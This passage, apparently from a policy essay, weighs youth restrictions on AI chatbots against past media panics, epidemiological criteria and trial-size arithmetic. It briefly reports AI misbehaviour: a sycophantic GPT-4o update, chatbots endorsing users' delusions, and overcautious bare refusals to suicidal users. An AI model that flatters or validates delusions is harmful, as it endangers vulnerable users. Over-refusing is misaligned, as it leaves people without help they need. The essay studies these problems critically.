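The size of the payment is weak evidence of how much harm Meta did. Scientific American reported that the company denied all wrongdoing, and the deal ended the trial before a verdict. A company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger loss, or to keep more of its internal documents from being revealed in court.

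The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* lists a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, compulsory breaks and limits on notifications. Meta had already offered "Take a Break", which nudged teenagers to close the app, but the states said very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Low use was also the V-chip's problem. The new daily limit, by contrast, stays in place if parents do nothing. Nobody yet knows whether two hours is the right limit, or whether teenagers will get around it by lying about their age.

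Experts told ABC News that these protections can't easily be applied to AI, because young people use it differently. A daily limit might help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night, but it would also cut off a teenager revising for an exam. It also wouldn't prevent a reply that encouraged suicide in the first five minutes.

### What users lost when AI companions changed

In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, for adults as well as minors. Later research on its users described mourning and worse mental health, although they could still talk to their companions. Users made similar complaints in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as a product upgrade. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. This episode is evidence that taking a chatbot away can hurt users, but it is little help in judging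 the benefits, because OpenAI's main aim wasn't to protect anyone.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure that harm. It covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or removed a chatbot that people used for companionship, half of them for safety or legal reasons. For 19 of the 30 cases, the researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change and the two weeks after it. They used software to detect language that suggested problems such as anxiety, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and compared the trend with the trend in forums on other subjects.

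In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had sounded suicidal before, about 22 would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Suicidal language increased more when users lost something central to the relationship, such as the character itself or the ability to have romantic conversations. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to save old conversations.

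The real effect may be smaller, for several reasons. The researchers generally included a change only if users had publicly complained about it, so changes that people took calmly are missing. The software was trained on forums about mental illness and may misclassify an angry joke about a "dead" chatbot as distress. People who post about a companion on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users are. The study also counted posts, so a rise might mean only that users who were already unhappy posted more.

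Removal still had drawbacks, and companies often handled it worse than they had to. They gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 cases and practical help in only 8. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended.

Character.AI gave minors, who had been among its keenest users, nearly four weeks' notice before barring them from open-ended chat. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 members of the company's official forum on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. Most created their own characters and used them to calm down, write stories and try out identities. Some of this was the kind of creative play adults usually encourage.

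Some users found the ban very distressing. But there seems to be no study of how the excluded teenagers fared over the following months, or of how many moved to another chatbot with weaker safeguards. The ban may also have protected some of them from serious harm, which posts on Reddit wouldn't show. Without a comparison group we can't weigh the distress against that protection, and the company's bankruptcy makes it less likely that anyone will get the data.

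### A refusal and a hotline number

Many assistants respond to talk of suicide by declining to continue and giving a crisis number. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that this may protect the company more than the teenage user. Some users take a refusal as a dismissal and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. More than half of young Americans with mental health needs get no support, and many teenagers can't arrange therapy without their parents.

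They propose that the chatbot should offer a short, already tested exercise, then help the teenager find a person to talk to. In a randomised study on a social media platform, some users got only the usual crisis-line message, while others also got a brief guided exercise. The second group became less hopeless and was more than twice as likely to use the resources offered. Morris runs Koko, a company that OpenAI and Character.AI pay to support their users' mental health, and both he and Schleider worked on some of the research they cite. The result from social media also may not hold for chatbots.

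OpenAI counted ChatGPT's referrals in the Raine case, and outside testers count the hotline numbers that assistants give, but neither figure shows whether anyone called. A company could test two responses that clinicians considered equally safe and see which one led more people to contact a helpline.

None of this weakens the case for refusing to explain how to kill oneself, but the present rule may make the assistant too cautious to help the person after it refuses.

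### Verdicts

| Restriction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comics Code | Excessive | Gutted an industry; no visible effect on delinquency |
| Family Viewing Hour | Ineffective | Violence moved to later in the evening |
| V-chip | Ineffective for most families | About one parent in six ever used it |
| Game ratings | Justified as help for parents | Far fewer shops sold Mature games to unaccompanied teenagers |
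| California's games law | Excessive | Weak evidence of harm, and ratings already prevented most sales |
| China's 2019 limit on play | Ineffective, on present evidence | No fall in heavy play |
| Suicide-reporting guidelines | Justified | Fewer suicides in Austria, at little cost to readers |
| Netflix's cut to *13 Reasons Why* | Unknown, but cheap | Researchers dispute whether the series caused deaths |
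| Australia's age limit | Ineffective at first; later effect unknown | Most children kept using the platforms |
| Meta's settlement | Unknown | Too recent |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play | Excessive for adults | Took the feature from everyone, without notice, to protect minors |
| Character.AI's ban for minors | Unknown | Distress for some; nobody has measured the benefit |
| Refusing to explain suicide methods | Probably justified | Similar to the reporting guidelines |
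| Giving only a refusal and a hotline number | Unknown | A fuller response did better in one trial outside chatbots |

The two clearest successes, suicide-reporting guidelines and game ratings, are both narrow. A newspaper can still report a death if it leaves out the method, and an adult can still buy a violent game. Compliance is also easy to check, since researchers can read the newspapers and the FTC could send a teenager into a shop to try to buy a game. Compliance with the Comics Code was easy to check too, but the code banned so much that checks only showed how much had been removed from comics.

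Both successes also depended on a fairly small number of people, such as editors and shop managers, changing how they did their jobs, whereas the V-chip needed millions of parents to learn how to program a television. AI companies have a similar advantage because they can change an assistant's behaviour for everyone at once. This increases both the benefit of a good rule and the harm from a bad one, which is a reason to restrict specific behaviour, such as describing suicide methods, before shutting out whole groups of users. A rule against "fostering dependence" is harder to assess because companies and critics haven't agreed on what would count as breaking it.

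## Combining the evidence: how a lab could tell harm from panic

AI companies have to decide now what their assistants may say, so they can't wait years to learn whether each restriction is justified. Epidemiologists and drug regulators also have to make decisions before anyone knows why people are falling ill, and researchers have started to adapt methods from both fields to chatbots.

### Hill's nine considerations

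The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), he asked when we can conclude, from two things occurring together, that one causes the other, and suggested nine points to consider. The table applies them to the claim that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier.

| Point | Question | Heavy chatbot use and loneliness |
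|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Small in the year-long studies |
| Consistency | Do different methods find it? | Surveys do; trials of light use found no clear effect |
| Specificity | Is the harm confined to exposed people? | No, loneliness has many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In one year-long study, each predicted the other |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Yes, but people choose how much to use |
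| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, less time with other people |
| Coherence | Does it fit what we already know? | Nothing well established rules it out |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Not clearly, so far |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | Researchers still dispute the effects of social media |

Hill meant these to help people judge whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does, not to be added up like a score. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and it is hard to think of another difference between the two groups that could produce such a gap. They died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate, which other differences, such as diet or lack of exercise, could more easily explain. The link between chatbots and loneliness is at best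 like the one between smoking and thrombosis.

Hill also warned that repeating the same kind of study can repeat the same mistake. Surveys in a dozen countries could all find that AI companion users are lonelier than non-users only because lonely people everywhere seek out companions.

Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues compared Hill's points with newer methods in *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020). They think a gradient is weaker evidence than many people believe, because a hidden common cause can easily produce one. They find negative controls more useful, which include outcomes the suspected cause couldn't have affected. For example, researchers could check whether today's heavy chatbot users were already lonelier than other people before chatbots existed. If the gap was just as large then, chatbots probably didn't create it.

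### Case reports as signals

Drug regulators take case reports seriously without treating them as proof. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a drug and an effect, and makes that link likely enough to be worth checking.

Drug-safety staff first decide whether a signal is documented well enough to justify a closer look. They then rank it by how serious the danger would be, assess all the evidence and recommend what to do. They discard duplicate reports and consider how many people take the drug. A case counts for more if the symptom began soon after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and has no other obvious cause. If they can't establish a causal link, they record the signal as refuted for the time being. Nobody formally recorded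 the claims about comics or video games as refuted, so people could repeat them for decades.

Researchers should count breakdowns among chatbot users per month of use, because someone who has used a chatbot for two years has had more time to have one than someone who joined last month. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* (Buchanan and Li, 2023) shows how ignoring such a difference can exaggerate a risk. In a trial of the cancer drug vandetanib, serious adverse events seemed 1.87 times as common among patients who took it, but those patients had stayed on treatment for about 89 weeks, compared with 37 for the others. An analysis that allowed for time gave a ratio of 1.4, which could easily have been chance.

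*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) treated 185 reports as signals of possible harm. Users who said a chatbot had harmed them, or their relatives, partners and friends, submitted the reports through a form run by the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Only 13 of the people affected were recorded as under 18, so rules for teenagers would miss most of any harm behind these reports.

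Most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon admitted was too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began drawing on earlier conversations. But the form opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events, so we should expect a peak around then whatever the cause. Chatbot use was also growing, as Morrin and colleagues point out. OpenAI could check whether signs of delusion became more common per user that spring, and whether they rose first among people who got the new memory feature first.

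Britain's medicines regulator collects reports of side effects through its Yellow Card scheme. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a similar system for chatbots, in which users, teachers and therapists could report cases, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme itself. The American Medical Association wants Congress to require adverse-event reporting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. Someone would first have to define what should be reported, and a review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, found that none of the studies it covered had defined an adverse event.

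### Proposals for faster evidence

Orben, who described how evidence about new technologies tends to arrive too late, has since suggested how to get it sooner. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that companies leave safety research to outsiders while withholding the data those outsiders need. This makes the research slow and inconclusive, which weakens the case for regulation, so companies have little reason to pay for anything better.

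According to a University of Cambridge summary, their proposals include public registries where people could report harm, and adding information about technology to existing records such as those of deaths. They also propose a standard called "minimum viable evidence", under which a panel of experts, members of the public or affected people would decide how much evidence of harm researchers need before testing remedies. The panel would ask for less evidence if the company had obstructed research or hidden its own safety tests.

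This lower threshold applies to testing a remedy, and needn't apply to banning a product. A company could try a late-night reminder to log off while researchers still disagree about whether chatbots disturb sleep. If users then slept better, that would also be evidence about the cause. Withholding data doesn't prove that a product is harmful, but companies can currently gain from it, and the lower threshold would remove some of that advantage.

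Like lawsuits, registries collect cases without a comparison group. They could give researchers signals to test, but they could not show how common the harm is.

### A research agenda on youth suicide

Because no study had followed young chatbot users to measure suicide risk, Zuromski and colleagues propose four priorities for research:

- learning how young people actually talk to chatbots about suicide, and which replies they find helpful
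- building tests and warning systems around the way teenagers talk, including hints spread over several conversations
- following young users over time to see who is helped and who is harmed
- finding out whether young people use the help that a chatbot recommends, and how to connect them with it

For the third of these, they suggest recruiting teenagers who are already at high risk, for instance in hospital. The teenagers would answer short questions several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. Researchers could match the answers with chat transcripts, taken either from a chatbot they provide or from logs the participants share. This could show whether suicidal thoughts usually grow stronger or weaker in the hours after a conversation. The study would still need to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the crisis that led the teenager to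 open it.

The fourth priority matters because chatbots get credit on many tests just for mentioning a helpline. Zuromski and colleagues cite one set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended. Researchers could work with crisis services to count how many users get in touch, and test whether more do so when the chatbot connects them directly to a counsellor.

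### How much proof is enough?

Hill thought the strength of evidence needed before acting depended on what would happen if we were wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do no great harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, fats or sugar they liked. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that people who cite Hill's nine points usually overlook this advice.

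We can write the idea as a simple rule. If *p* is the probability that a restriction would prevent a harm of size *H*, and the restriction itself costs *C*, it is worth having when

p × H > C

When *H* is a child's death and *C* is close to zero, even a small *p* is enough to justify a restriction. A restriction that takes something useful from millions of people needs a much higher *p*.

People who favour precaution argue that we should act before we have proof if the harm is grave and irreversible. In 2023 the US Surgeon General's office urged policymakers to limit children's access to social media because nobody had shown it to be safe enough. *An Echo Chamber of One* takes a similar view of "AI psychosis", saying that doctors' debate over whether it is a separate illness "must not become a reason for delay". *The Case Against Social Media*, from Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel,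 counts the observations of parents, teachers and clinicians as evidence. These observers see things that questionnaires miss, but they also read the news, so the alarm partly shapes their views.

Others want better proof because restrictions do harm too. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that research didn't show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. Ambrose argues that banning chatbots would deprive children of something useful without addressing the actual dangers.

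*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports from the Surgeon General's office and the National Academies, which were supposedly describing the same science, along with advice from the American Psychological Association. The three organisations cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of the 617 articles appeared in more than one of their lists. A reader who relied on any one of these sources would have seen only part of the evidence.

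Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that reviewers tend to trust randomised trials over observational studies, and often conclude that concern is overstated. But a trial that changes one girl's habits and not her friends' would miss the group-wide harm that Haidt describes.

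The argument from irreversible harm is strongest when only one of the choices could lead to a death, and it isn't clear that this is true of AI. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The students may be mistaken about what stopped them, but if even a few are right, taking the companion away could also be fatal. Precaution therefore clearly supports rules against particular dangerous replies, but it gives much less support to excluding everyone under 18.

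### A procedure in seven steps

A company could combine these methods as follows.

1. State the claim so that it could fail. "Chatbots harm teenagers" can't fail, because some teenager will always be worse off. A testable claim names the users, the feature, the outcome, the period and the alternative. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare a companion both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. If users are better off than with nothing but worse off than with a better design, the company should fix the companion and not remove it.

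2. Check the source cases. Investigators should remove duplicates, read complete logs and find out what else was happening in the person's life. Nobody outside Wertham's circle could do this until decades after the Comics Code.

3. Find the route to harm in transcripts. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that existing symptoms may drive someone to use a chatbot, which then makes the symptoms worse. Investigators therefore need to start reading well before the crisis. When Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed real chats to parents and experts in child development, parents tended to react to a single alarming message, while experts looked for a pattern over time. Software can search for both. But as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) explains, software that monitors replies measures how the AI behaves, and researchers still have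 to show that the behaviour leads to harm.

4. Compare with the base rate. The company should count outcomes per user, with the same definitions each year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched a public database for harmful American incidents in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The database relies on news reports, so the increase could reflect more harm, more users or more interested journalists.

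5. Test by staggered release. When the company changes a feature, it chooses at random which accounts get the change first, and compares them with the accounts that are still waiting.

6. Weigh the severity of the harm against the cost of the restriction, including the cost to people who were never at risk.

7. Set a review date, and write down in advance which results would lead the company to tighten, loosen or drop the rule. Otherwise a restriction can survive for years because nobody wants the blame for removing it.

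None of these steps should delay a fix for behaviour that nobody would defend, such as helping with a suicide note.

### How many people a test needs

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the size of such a test:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is now the usual rate of the outcome, and *d* is the change the test should detect. With this many people, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d*, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

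OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. To detect a rise of a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, the company would need

16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million people per group

Deaths are much rarer, so they need far larger groups.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week | 0.15% | 10% | 1.07 million |
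| Suicide in a year | 10 per 100,000 | 10% | 16 million |
| Suicide among minors in a year | 3 per 100,000 | 10% | 53 million |
| Suicide in a year | 10 per 100,000 | 1% | 1.6 billion |

OpenAI could run the test of suicidal planning with about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. No university could run it without a company's help, since even the largest chatbot trials described earlier had only a couple of thousand participants. A company with 20 million users could also run it, but couldn't test for a 10% change in suicides, which takes 32 million people in total. Even OpenAI could barely detect a 10% change in suicides among minors, and nobody could detect a 1% change at any age. So when a company reports finding no increase in deaths, it should also report how large an increase it could have missed.

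Measurement errors raise the number of people needed. If half the people the software flagged were false alarms, a 10% rise in real cases would increase the number flagged by only 5%, and each group would need about 4.3 million people. A warmer chatbot might also encourage people to confide more, so the number of flagged users could rise even if nobody felt worse. The company should therefore survey some people from both groups outside the chat. To count deaths, it would have to match accounts with official records.

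### What ethics allows

A company shouldn't give people a version it believes is harmful just to measure the harm, or withhold a safeguard it has good reason to think works. But it can test two versions if it doesn't know which is safer, or remove a suspect feature from some accounts before others. It can also stagger the release of a new feature it would otherwise have given to everyone on the same day.

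Suppose such a feature raised the rate of suicidal planning by a tenth. In a test with 1.07 million people per group, about 160 extra people would show signs of it in a week. If the company released the feature to a billion users at once, about 150,000 extra people would show signs of it, and without a comparison group the company might never find out why.

Those 160 people still matter, so an independent ethics committee should approve the test and decide beforehand when to stop it. People in both groups should get the same help in a crisis. Experiments on minors need stricter limits, and usually a parent's permission. Some parents would refuse, and some teenagers wouldn't want their parents to know they confide in a chatbot, so the teenagers who took part might not be typical.

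### Romantic role-play with minors

*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. One testable claim behind this rule is that teenagers who can have a romance with a chatbot become more dependent on it, and see their friends less, than similar teenagers who use the same chatbot without romance.

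In the best-known case among the sources, Sewell Setzer became romantically attached to a chatbot before his suicide. The chatbot also responded poorly when he talked about suicide, so his case can't show how much the romance and those responses each contributed. Such romances could plausibly cause harm, since warm chatbots made adults more attached without improving their well-being. Parents and experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues worried about language that resembled grooming, but they also thought that suitable conversations could help teenagers rehearse real relationships. We don't have a good comparison of teenagers who have had chatbot romances with similar teenagers who haven't.

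Because American states have introduced their rules at different times, researchers could study the effects of romantic role-play without assigning 14-year-olds to it, which no ethics committee should allow. Where an app changed its behaviour only in the states that required it, they could compare teenagers in those states with teenagers elsewhere.

The evidence of harm is thin, but the rule also takes little away from teenagers, who can still get help with schoolwork, ask for advice about a crush or read a love story. I think this justifies the rule for now, with a review after perhaps two years. The rule should cover chatbots that act as a teenager's romantic partner, but not questions about sex and relationships. If the comparison between states found no difference in dependence or friendships, the argument that these chatbots cause harm would be much weaker. Many parents would still object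 to a company's product acting as their child's romantic partner, but that is a moral objection, and the company should present it as one.

### Erotic fiction for adults

In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for adults, and OpenAI had no launch date for its adult mode, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Three fears support this restriction: that erotic fiction harms the adults who request it, that minors will get access, and that the model will produce scenes even a permissive company would forbid.

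There is very little evidence of harm to adults. The adviser who warned of a "sexy suicide coach" was worried about emotional attachment, which is a reason to be careful with a chatbot that plays the user's lover. It is a much weaker reason to stop a chatbot from writing a story about two other people, since adults can already buy such stories in bookshops. A staggered release would be fairly easy because adults can consent. OpenAI could give access in random order to verified adults who asked for it, then compare their sleep, relationships and dependence on the chatbot with those of people still waiting.

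Access by minors is a more serious problem. OpenAI's age prediction reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which is a good reason not to rely on it for erotica. OpenAI could require proof of age for this feature alone. Some adults would have to give up some privacy to use it, but the choice would be theirs. The forbidden scenes are a reason to delay the feature until OpenAI can reliably filter them out.

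Hill's standard requires strong evidence before a company denies adults something they like, and the evidence that erotic fiction harms them is far too weak. The ban is defensible as a temporary measure while OpenAI improves its age checks and filters, but then it should have a review date. OpenAI may also decide, as many publishers do, that erotica isn't worth the trouble, but that would be a business decision, and the company shouldn't describe it as protecting users.

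### When a lab judges its own product

This procedure relies heavily on the company, which holds the logs, chooses the definitions and profits if it finds nothing wrong. Zuromski and colleagues point out that the companies that develop chatbots also develop the measures for judging them. A company that fears lawsuits may also restrict its chatbot too much, because a family can sue over a dangerous reply but hardly anyone sues over an unhelpful refusal.

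In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the teenage version proves OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults because the harm is profitable. Having two versions doesn't prove this, since the same restriction can burden adults more than teenagers. Internal records could provide better evidence. Elgan would be right if they showed that OpenAI had tested a safeguard on adults, found that it reduced distress, and dropped it because people then used ChatGPT less.

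Outside researchers can have conflicts of interest too. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, one author runs the support group that collected the reports, and two others have received OpenAI funding for separate research. They disclosed these ties, so readers can take them into account, but readers can't check the original reports, which remain private to protect the people who wrote them.

Drug companies also monitor their own products, but in Europe they must tell regulators about signals that pass an initial review. Regulators also search a shared database of case reports themselves, so they could still find a pattern that a company overlooked or chose to ignore. AI companies have no comparable check.

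*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that AI companies share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities, including worrying conversations after which nobody reported harm. Researchers need those cases for comparison. Conversations about suicide or delusions are hard to anonymise because people mention their schools, families and jobs. It would be safer to let approved researchers analyse the logs on a secure system and take away only the totals.

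The same paper recommends that companies publish their safety experiments whatever the result. This is easier to enforce if companies publicly register the plan for each study in advance, because others then know to expect a result and can ask for it if it doesn't appear. Some journals even accept studies for publication before the results are known. A company could still choose an easy question to study, so outsiders should help choose the questions.

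Stanford researchers recommend using independent evaluators and giving outside auditors access to models. An auditor with such access could test thousands of replies, but would need logs and follow-up surveys to learn what happened to users. If the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would still have a conflict of interest. A regulator could avoid this by charging every large AI company a fee and appointing the auditors itself.

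AI companies could do some of this without a law. Before its next big change to the teenage version of ChatGPT, OpenAI could publish the claim it is testing, the size of the groups and the date of the review. It could also let a university assign the groups at random and keep a copy of the list, so that nobody could quietly change the comparison after seeing the results.
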